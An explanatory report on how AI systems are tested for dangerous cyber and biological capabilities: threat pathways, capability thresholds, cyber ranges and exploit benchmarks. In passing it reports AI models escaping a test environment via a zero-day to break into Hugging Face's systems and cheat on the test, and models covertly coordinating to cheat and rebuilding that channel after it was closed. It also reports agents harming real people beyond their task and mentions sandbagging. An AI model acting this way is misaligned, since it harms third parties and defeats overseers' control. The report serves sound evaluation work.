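# Testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and what the results can establish for safety thresholds

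## What a dangerous-capability test is and what depends on its result

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI system can do something that would cause or enable severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through weapons-relevant biology. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, ran one on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. AISI gave the model a foothold in a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones and told it to take over the entire network, a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

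AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that the model can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it access. The simulation had no security staff and little of the defensive software that real companies often install, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would successfully attack a well-defended system.

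The failures were also hard to interpret. AISI tested Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a second cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks safely), which focuses on industrial control systems. The model never finished it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so its skill with industrial equipment went largely unmeasured. The negative result also applied only to the version tested, and within a few weeks a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) had completed the range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that the newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

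### The working vocabulary

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable severe harm, whether or not the system tends to use it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine, including cyber-offence, persuasion, help with acquiring weapons, and a model's ability to spread copies of itself and earn the money to run them. They were concerned with very large harms, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

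Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm. By this standard, an impressive skill is not necessarily dangerous. To judge whether it is, testers need a threat pathway, the sequence of steps by which a given actor, with given resources, would get from access to the model to a given harm. For example, a model's explanation of uranium enrichment does next to nothing for a hobbyist, who still has no centrifuges, but it might greatly help a state that already has the engineers and the plant.

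Testers then need a reference target, which is the system, task or level of human performance against which they try the claimed capability. The Last Ones was both a reference target and a proxy task, a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the harmful one because success on it seems to indicate the same ability. In biology, proxy tasks resemble the harmful act much less closely. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the ideal experiment, in which testers would tell determined people with no relevant training to produce and release an actual weapon, give some of them the model and the rest only search engines and textbooks, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run that experiment. Testers can substitute a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties in the laboratory or, more cheaply and more commonly, use written questions.

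Karnofsky's experiment would measure uplift, which is the difference a model makes to what people achieve, compared with people who have only the other available resources. The comparison with other resources is important. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines uplift as the help a model gives beyond what the person already knows, and by that standard a good chemistry textbook provides uplift too.

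Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of, through tools, instructions, computing budget or further training. Safeguards are the refusals, screening programs, monitoring and access limits that keep people from using a deployed model for harm. A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

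### Can it, would it, and can someone make it

Evidence about what a model can do does not establish what it would do unprompted, or what a member of the public could get out of the released product. In its test of Mythos Preview, AISI explicitly told the model to attack, so the result is evidence about the model's capability, not about whether it would attack without instructions.

Propensity is whether a model would use a dangerous capability, not just whether it could. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The test involved hacking, but nobody had asked the models to do this. CSIS's account treats the episode as a case of both dangerous capability and misalignment. Musheno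 adds that the two need not occur together, since a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but well behaved. Propensity is also harder to test than capability. Researchers can give a model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does, but Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that good behaviour in such a test proves little, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

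AISI also tests the strength of a model's safeguards by timing how long its staff need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safety rules. Between one generation of models and the next, the time rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, though AISI still found some way past the protections of every system it tested. These times measure the safeguards, not what the model could do for someone who got past them, so capability testers often turn the safeguards off. AISI did this when it ran two OpenAI models on its much harder Zero Energy cyber range, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.

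A model can have a dangerous capability and still be fit for release if its safeguards hold, but whether they hold is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. This is how OpenAI could, without contradiction, release GPT-6 Astra widely on 3 September 2026 while stating in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability. Some tests produce evidence about both capability and safeguards. Scale AI ran about 30 models on DualChem, its set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale also found that models which recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most scenarios. That finding is evidence only about safeguards, while the accuracy scores are evidence only about capability.

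Strictly, dangerous-capability testing concerns only what a model can do, but the model's propensities can sometimes distort the result. A model with a reason to hide its ability might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might also cheat to get a pass it does not deserve, as the models that raided Hugging Face tried to do.

### If a model can do X, protection Y must be in place

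As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Developers can then judge the model by its abilities, without predicting who will get hold of it or what goals it will pursue.

Karnofsky's essay turns this into a commitment that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. In his example, X is the ability to give a malicious actor advice good enough to create a substantial chance of that actor producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights. The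 weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief who had them could remove its refusals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the same structure. OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires protections during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

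Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can sign the same commitment, because the second group thinks it will require little of them beyond testing. But the arrangement also depends heavily on the test, which can err in either direction.

Testers can miss a capability, concluding that the model cannot do X when it can, so the protections stay off. This happens when elicitation is poor, even if the testers are careful. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could improve its performance significantly. Testers can also raise a false alarm, concluding that the model can do X when in any sense that matters it cannot. The model may have memorised similar problems from its training data, or passed a proxy task much easier than the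 harm itself. The developer and its customers then bear the burden of unnecessary protections. OpenAI conceded that its limits on Astra's cyber abilities would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such limits may be justified when the danger is real, but when the alarm is false, defenders lose the help without any gain in safety.

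Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A developer who is more worried about missing a dangerous capability can act when tests suggest it is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer. It improves safety but causes more false alarms.

A success shows that the model can do at least that task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this budget, did not get it to. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group deeply sceptical of current safety methods, conclude that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. This seems too strong in practice for misuse by people because, as their own paper points out, testers can rule out misuse if they are better than the likely attacker at finding what the model can do, even if they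 don't find everything. A well-funded institute can probably outdo an amateur, but Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion looks right when the threat is a large state's intelligence service or a model acting on its own.

### From "not yet" to "cannot rule out"

In 2023, before OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested whether the models could spread and sustain themselves. In the GPT-4 tests, the team had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs website. Britain set up AISI the same year, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December. By September 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had comparable policies, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one.

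In most of the tests in those years, models did not yet show dangerous capabilities. They succeeded at under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk from around the time of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google DeepMind researcher said the company's tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where radical action would be justified. The tests were easy, which was sensible for getting reassurance, since a model that cannot answer questions about chemistry will hardly replace an expert adviser on chemical weapons. But passing such a test shows very little, and models were about to start passing. The researcher also said that scores on most of DeepMind's tests had risen by about 20% in two or three months, and that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had added roughly another 30%.

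By 2025 the apprentice-level figure was around 50%, and a model had completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks.

OpenAI's decisions changed along with its models' scores. In June 2025, by OpenAI's own later account, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and the company set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing. In August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical cyber level for the model then known as Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused activities with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model. The company was limiting its own work before it could show either that the model had the capability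 (ruling it in) or that the model lacked it (ruling it out). In 2024 the same uncertainty would most likely have counted as not yet reaching the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ruled the capability in.

Since then, more has come to depend on such findings. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model may move from research to employee use, and then to public use. It also confirms that the company is holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed extending the if-then rule across the industry. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal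 leaves open who would enforce the rule.

### Who runs the tests

Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observes that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. This has advantages, because developers know how they trained a model, can work on it more directly than an outsider who reaches it over the internet, and can test it before it is finished. The drawback is that the company judging the test results also wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which protections a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

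Governments also have their own testing bodies. The British government says AISI has the largest testing team of any state-backed body. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes the model's scores on a test of turning a given software vulnerability into a working attack. In August the White House settled a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that participation is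 voluntary for American developers.

Outside specialists run the other tests, sometimes under contract to a developer and sometimes with a government. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 and Claude with their developers' cooperation. Scale AI built DualChem with the American institute and kept the questions private so that no model could learn them in training.

Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a badly managed test for self-spreading could end with a model actually spreading. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents it was testing had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and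 resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

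## Turning a claimed capability into a statement that can be tested

The claim "this model can hack anything" is too vague to test. A single failure refutes the literal claim, but the person who made it will reply that they never meant literally anything. If we read it loosely, any success seems to support it, even a break-in on an old laptop that an amateur could manage. To make the claim testable, testers have to specify who is attacking, where they start, what resources they have, what they are attacking, what counts as success, and how much a person helps.

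Changing any one of these produces a different claim. AISI started Mythos Preview inside the simulated company network, so its three successes support a claim about an attacker who already has access, not about whether the model could break in from outside. Human help also changes the claim, because if an expert redirects the model whenever it goes wrong, the result partly reflects the expert's ability.

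Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend working backwards from the decision that the test will inform. They imagine an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system's deployment, and who worries that software developers with no security training will use it to attack critical infrastructure. Specifying the attacker more narrowly changes which capabilities the test should measure. If the official is worried only about developers who work at the targeted plant, the model's skill at researching a target from outside hardly matters, because these people already know the network. Its ability to help them spread from one machine to the rest matters more, and Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at code that does this and causes damage 10% of the time.

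They also want thresholds that experts can apply to the results without arguing. People will disagree about what a threshold means, but they should have that disagreement at the design stage, before anyone has a result to defend.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is much more specific than "can hack anything", but it still leaves several of the six things unspecified. A model can reach the threshold by meeting either of two conditions. The first, which I will call the zero-day condition, is that a model equipped with tools can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and can do this "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day is a software flaw that the maintainers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. The second,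 the novel-attack condition, is that the model "can devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened ..." when given "only a high level desired goal".

The boundary between OpenAI's High and Critical levels depends largely on a few adjectives. High also covers automated attacks from start to finish, provided the targets are "reasonably hardened", and automated discovery of flaws that are "operationally relevant". The boundary matters because OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, while a High model can be developed further under tighter security.

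Security researchers grade flaws by how much they let an attacker do. To test for "all severity levels", testers would need targets with flaws ranging from minor to severe, and a grading scale, which the threshold does not specify. One reader might require a working exploit of every grade in each system, while another might require only the worst grade, because a model that finds the worst flaws will also find the minor ones. Attackers often combine several modest flaws to take full control of a computer, and readers could also disagree about whether this counts as one severe exploit or several modest ones.

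To define "many", testers have to choose both a number of successes and the number of systems the model may try, since succeeding on ten systems out of ten is very different from succeeding on ten out of a thousand. OpenAI describes the harm in terms of exploits "for all software", so a reader who interprets "many" in light of that harm will want success across very different kinds of software, while one who uses the word's ordinary meaning may be satisfied with success on a dozen similar web servers.

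A "hardened" system has strong security controls and as few known weaknesses as its owners can manage, and a test would have to list those controls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, concedes in its report on cyber risk that there is limited consensus on what counts as security "best practice", though Meta's own threshold includes examples such as up-to-date software and a login check beyond the password. I expect the hardest disagreement to be about whether a network with all the listed controls is still hardened when nobody is watching it.

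"Real-world critical systems" is hard to test because testers can't let a model attack a working power grid. They can run the real software in isolation. Some readers will accept this as real-world, but others will object that the copy lacks the forgotten machines and odd settings of a live network. "Critical" might mean power and water plants, or it might include any software those plants rely on, such as a common operating system. The flaws also have to be new. As Gekker and colleagues point out, a model may remember a published flaw from its training data or look it up online, but if testers cut off internet access, the test no longer resembles an attack by someone who has it.

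Somebody always has to start the run, so "without human intervention" must allow some human action. Testers would have to decide in advance what people may do after the start, and record everything they do. Most readers would accept someone restarting a crashed computer, but they might well object to someone choosing which software to examine, or sorting the model's real discoveries from its false alarms, which can take a lot of expertise. The threshold also allows the model to use tools, and a tool experts built for one particular target contains some of their judgement about how to attack it.

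The novel-attack condition omits "many", "critical" and the severity levels. A model could in principle meet it by attacking a few well-defended companies without finding any zero-days, because OpenAI also mentions new methods of command and control, the means by which an attacker directs the machines they have taken over. A test would give the model a goal, such as obtaining a certain file, without hints about how to achieve it, and experts would then compare the model's attack with known ones. They would probably disagree about whether it was "novel", since most attacks recombine known techniques and only some experts may count a new combination as a new strategy. "High level" is also a matter of degree. For example, AISI's instruction to take over the entire network specified the target but not the method.

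### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became pressing on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable unreleased model. They used a zero-day vulnerability to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. Weeks earlier, according to a timeline that CSIS describes, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that had accidentally been made impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

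OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 at High. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several outside experts thought this was too low. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the internally deployed model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, thought a plain reading put the models at Critical, since they had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and chained several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

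Johnson also saw how someone could defend the lower rating. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the ones used against Hugging Face qualified. The models may have needed to show a more severe kind, such as one giving them control of the kernel, the core of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, restates the threshold in almost the same words and confirms the High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not explain how the attack compares with the threshold.

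The point about severity applies only to the zero-day condition, and a model can qualify by meeting either condition. The critics' case looks stronger under the novel-attack condition. The models were pursuing a goal, nobody had told them to reach it by breaking into another company, and they carried out the attack from start to finish. It remains uncertain whether their strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face's systems were hardened.

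More testing could not have resolved that uncertainty, because it depends on what OpenAI means by "hardened". Rerunning the attack a thousand times on an exact copy of Hugging Face's systems would have shown how often OpenAI's models succeed against systems like these, but not whether such systems count as hardened. If OpenAI had published a list of required controls, someone could have checked Hugging Face's systems against it without running a model. If the threshold had explicitly required control of the kernel, investigators could have checked the logs to see whether the models had obtained it.

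OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute over how to read its framework. In February 2026, safety experts accused it of skipping required protections against misalignment after GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach High in cyber. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. The framework uses that phrase to describe the risk, but its list of required safeguards has no such condition.

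Loose wording is sometimes reasonable. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, points out that vague thresholds were practical while models were failing easy tests, since a model that does badly on those is far from the threshold on almost any reading. OpenAI also deliberately leaves room for its Safety Advisory Group to use "holistic judgment", which lets the group discount a faulty test or consider evidence that nobody anticipated. In April 2025, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. But by the summer of 2026, its models were close enough for the details to matter, and it was still applying essentially the same wording. When models are that close, vague wording mostly gives discretion to the company whose model is being tested.

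### Three kinds of assessment

Testers who have a clear statement must still decide how directly to test it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three approaches, which differ greatly in cost and in the conclusions they support.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already assessed, usually on automated tests that take a few days. If the new model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, the developer can conclude that it is safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that was safe with certain safeguards, the same safeguards should be enough. This works well for smaller models and minor updates. It is much less useful for a model that outperforms all earlier ones, because there is no suitable model to compare it with. Near a threshold, even a small rise in the score might reflect an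 important gain in real ability.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that stops most attackers, then test whether the model can help people past it or get past it alone. In cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests steps such as finding a zero-day, writing complex malware and gaining higher privileges inside a network. Testing can take a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model cannot help with a step that the attack really requires, the danger is low even if the model is good at everything else. But the experts may have chosen the wrong step, and an attacker might combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. Clearing every bottleneck does not show that a model can carry out the entire attack, though the developer may reasonably add safeguards at that point or move on to a more realistic test.

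That more realistic test is a threat simulation, in which people or models attempt a large part of the attack from beginning to end. AISI's The Last Ones is one, although its network was weakly defended. A simulation does not depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck, and its results can help estimate how much the risk has grown. The Frontier Model Forum considers it the most direct measure widely available, but warns that a failure may be due to the experiment's design or to too few participants. A simulation can also overstate what a real attacker could do, because giving participants a laboratory, the materials and a clear goal removes some of the obstacles an attacker would face. Because these studies are expensive, the Forum suggests running them periodically to learn about AI models in general, rather than for every release.

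Developers would normally start with the approach that needs the fewest resources and do more only if the results don't reassure them. For the Critical threshold, a comparison with earlier models can show that a small new model is far below it. Testers would need something close to a full simulation to show that a leading model has reached it.

### Limit evals

Karnofsky proposes that every threshold come with a "limit eval", by which he means the hardest test of the capability that someone could in principle run within about a year. For help with biological weapons, for example, the model might have to guide an amateur through an entire laboratory task that is safe but as difficult as making the weapon. There is a partial precedent in the Nth Country Experiment, in which the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without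 access to classified information. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

One of his cyber thresholds is the ability to raise a moderately resourced state's hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services. For the limit eval, testers would recruit people like those who work in such a programme, give them the model, and have them attempt attacks as difficult as those the best services have managed. The targets would be organisations that had agreed to take part, and the attackers would leave sensitive data alone and explain afterwards how they got in. OpenAI's threshold doesn't involve human experts, so its limit eval would have the model attack consenting, well-defended organisations by itself. I doubt that many organisations would volunteer after the Hugging Face attack.

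A model that passed a limit eval might still be unable to do the harm in the real world, where conditions differ from those of any controlled test, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky therefore thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This seems right to me. The main attraction of the idea is that it gives developers a point, agreed in advance, after which they can no longer put off safeguards by asking for a harder test.

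Limit evals can be useful even if nobody runs them. Once people know what the hardest test would be, they can design tests that are easier to run and that measure skills the limit eval requires. A model that fails one of these would presumably fail the limit eval too. The designers have to show that the limit eval does require the skill they chose, since a model may find a way to succeed without it.

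The full versions would be slow and expensive. Testers must recruit skilled people, find willing partners and allow enough time for serious attempts. To test zero-day discovery, an evaluator might also want to buy a zero-day, so that the target has a flaw that is not yet public. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that one would cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the evaluator would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company told the evaluator that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would be cheaper, but it would expose other people's systems to the capability being tested.

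### A worked example

Suppose a regulator hears that a new model "can hack anything" and wants to know whether it would let an unskilled criminal break into a water company's computers. Testers would need to settle on numbers like the ones below before starting, though these are only illustrative.

| What to fix | The choice in this example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal with no security training who can type an instruction and pay for computing |
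| Starting position | Outside the network, with no password and no accomplice inside |
| Resources | The model with its safeguards off, freely available security tools, $10,000 of computing and five days per attempt |
| Target | An isolated copy of a water company's office network, with up-to-date software, a second login check, intrusion alarms and two defenders on duty |
| Outcome | The model copies a marked file from the main server before the defenders shut it out |
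| Human help | One sentence naming the network and the file; after that, staff may only restart crashed machines |

The testable statement is that the model succeeds in at least 15% of attempts under these conditions. The testers plan 20 attempts and write down the scoring rules before the first one. The Frontier Model Forum calls this preregistration and values it because it makes the criteria harder to adjust to suit the result. It also warns that testers often discover design flaws only after they start, so the plan should allow corrections if the testers record them and repeat any affected attempts.

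Three or more successes would confirm the statement for the regulator's purposes, as long as reviewers can see from the logs that the model beat the network's defences rather than exploiting a mistake in the test. These successes would not put the model at Critical under OpenAI's zero-day condition, which would require similar results on many other systems. They would be relevant to the novel-attack condition if experts judged the strategy to be new.

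Failures are harder to interpret, because a well-maintained network may have no weakness that anyone could find in five days. The testers therefore include at least one zero-day in the network and have a skilled human team try to break in first. If the team also fails, the model's failures mean very little. If the team succeeds and the model fails all 20 attempts, the result counts against the statement, because a model with a true success rate of 15% would fail 20 independent attempts only about 4% of the time (0.85 to the power of 20). As Barnett and Thiergart would point out, this still does not rule out success with better tools or a larger budget. One or two successes would be inconclusive, so the testers should decide beforehand how many more attempts to make in that case.

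## Choosing targets and building the test setting

An isolated copy of a water company's network, with two defenders on duty, takes a lot of money and staff time to build and run. Testers usually begin with cheaper targets and move to more realistic ones as models improve. The common settings for cyber tests, roughly from least to most realistic, are as follows.

| Setting | What it adds | What it costs |
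|---|---|---|
| Isolated puzzle with a hidden answer | A clear pass or fail, cheap to repeat | It tests one skill at a time, without a network or defenders |
| Known vulnerability in real software | Code that people actually use, with its normal protections | The model may remember the flaw |
| Simulated network with a planted route | A long attack in which each step depends on earlier ones | The designers guarantee that a way through exists |
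| Hardened network with no planted route | A weakness that nobody put there on purpose | A failure may only mean that there was nothing to find |
| Current off-the-shelf products | Attacks that would work on systems in use today | Someone has to report and fix every new flaw |

The order is rough, because a setting can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. A simulated office network, for example, represents an entire attack much better than an old flaw in the Chrome browser does, even though the flaw is real.

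### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The simplest setting is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle that security professionals have long used for training and competitions. The designer hides a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and the model has to break in and read it. Scoring takes no expert judgment, since the model either submits the right text or doesn't.

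AISI sorts its puzzles into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It lets recent models use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt at the upper two tiers, compared with 2.5 million at the lower two.

By April 2026, the apprentice tier barely distinguished the leading models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reported that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of apprentice tasks, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6. The expert tier, where no model had completed a task before April 2025, still showed clear differences. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave expert-level scores of 71.4% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. AISI had earlier put Mythos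 Preview at 73%, so a gap of two or three points at this tier probably means little.

AISI was also running out of hard puzzles. Its collection had only six tasks that should take an expert eight hours or more, and in May AISI reported that Mythos Preview had solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. This is saturation, which means models solve nearly all of a test and it no longer measures how capable they are. AISI keeps the limit partly because success rates without it are too high to show a trend. OpenAI has also retired its own puzzle set because of saturation, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

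Writing harder puzzles would only partly help, because a puzzle leaves out much of what makes an intrusion difficult. Its target is small and known to have a flaw, so the model can skip the long search for a promising place to look. Ghanem (2025) wrote in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own networks partly because the puzzles were limited in complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI planned to give these networks varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools, but the two ranges it used in spring 2026 still had no active defenders.

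### Known flaws in real software

ExploitBench uses 41 vulnerabilities that maintainers have already fixed in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. For each one, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the flaw, the change that fixed it and the usual debugging tools. It must build a working exploit, but doesn't have to find the flaw itself. The test resembles real crime in this respect, since attackers can also read a published fix and target people who haven't installed it.

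Making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. Anthropic explains in its account of ExploitBench that triggering a bug proves that someone can reach it, but not that an attacker could do any harm with it. The benchmark therefore checks for 16 separate abilities in five tiers. The lowest tier is reaching the faulty code. Further up, the model has to cause a crash or other misbehaviour, then gain some ability to read and change the program's memory. The top tier is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they like.

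The model has five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, the model gets full credit for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different abilities it showed across the five attempts, divided by 16. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws. A model could therefore score around 50% by showing half the abilities on every flaw, or by achieving arbitrary code execution on half the flaws and showing no abilities on the rest, though these two models would be very different from a security point of view.

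A perfect score is easier to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's 100% means that it took control at least once in five attempts for each of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. But the target was the JavaScript engine with its ordinary protections, and a full browser puts further barriers around the engine.

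A second benchmark, ExploitGym, covers a wider range of software. Its 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system, and it turns security protections on and off to measure how much each hinders the model. *ExploitGym* reports that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI later ran an updated version with 869 flaws, on which Astra succeeded 42.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3%.

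Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is compatible with its perfect score on ExploitBench because ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress. The model must run its own code on the target to retrieve a flag, and a separate AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw rather than an unrelated bug or shortcut.

### When the model may already know the answer

OpenAI itself doubts the 100% score because ExploitBench's flaws are old enough that descriptions of them, and perhaps complete exploits, may have been in Astra's training data. Such contamination lets a model pass a test of skill by remembering. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the 2023 flaw it was given, then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control. Remembering known flaws could help a criminal attack an out-of-date browser, but it is poor evidence that the model can work out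 an exploit for a flaw it has never seen.

OpenAI's remedy was a new set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws. They were spread over 13 releases of Chrome and became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, but the benchmark cuts a model off after 300 turns, and OpenAI says Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

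Memory may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%. The new set is also harder, because it tests for arbitrary code execution in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution under the test's conditions, so the highest possible score may be below 100% by an unknown amount. The new set still gives good evidence that Astra's lead over Sol doesn't come only from better recall. While working on the new set, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have remembered.

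The training data for a model built in 2027 may well cover every flaw disclosed in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI would then need a new set of flaws for its tests. An alternative is to write the target software privately. SRE-Bench does this with 19 programs, compiled in various ways to make 262 test files. The model has to work out what each program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% at the first attempt and Sol 55.9%. Private programs remain useful for longer, as long as nobody leaks them, but nobody depends on them, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model could carry out a real attack.

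### Networks with a planted route

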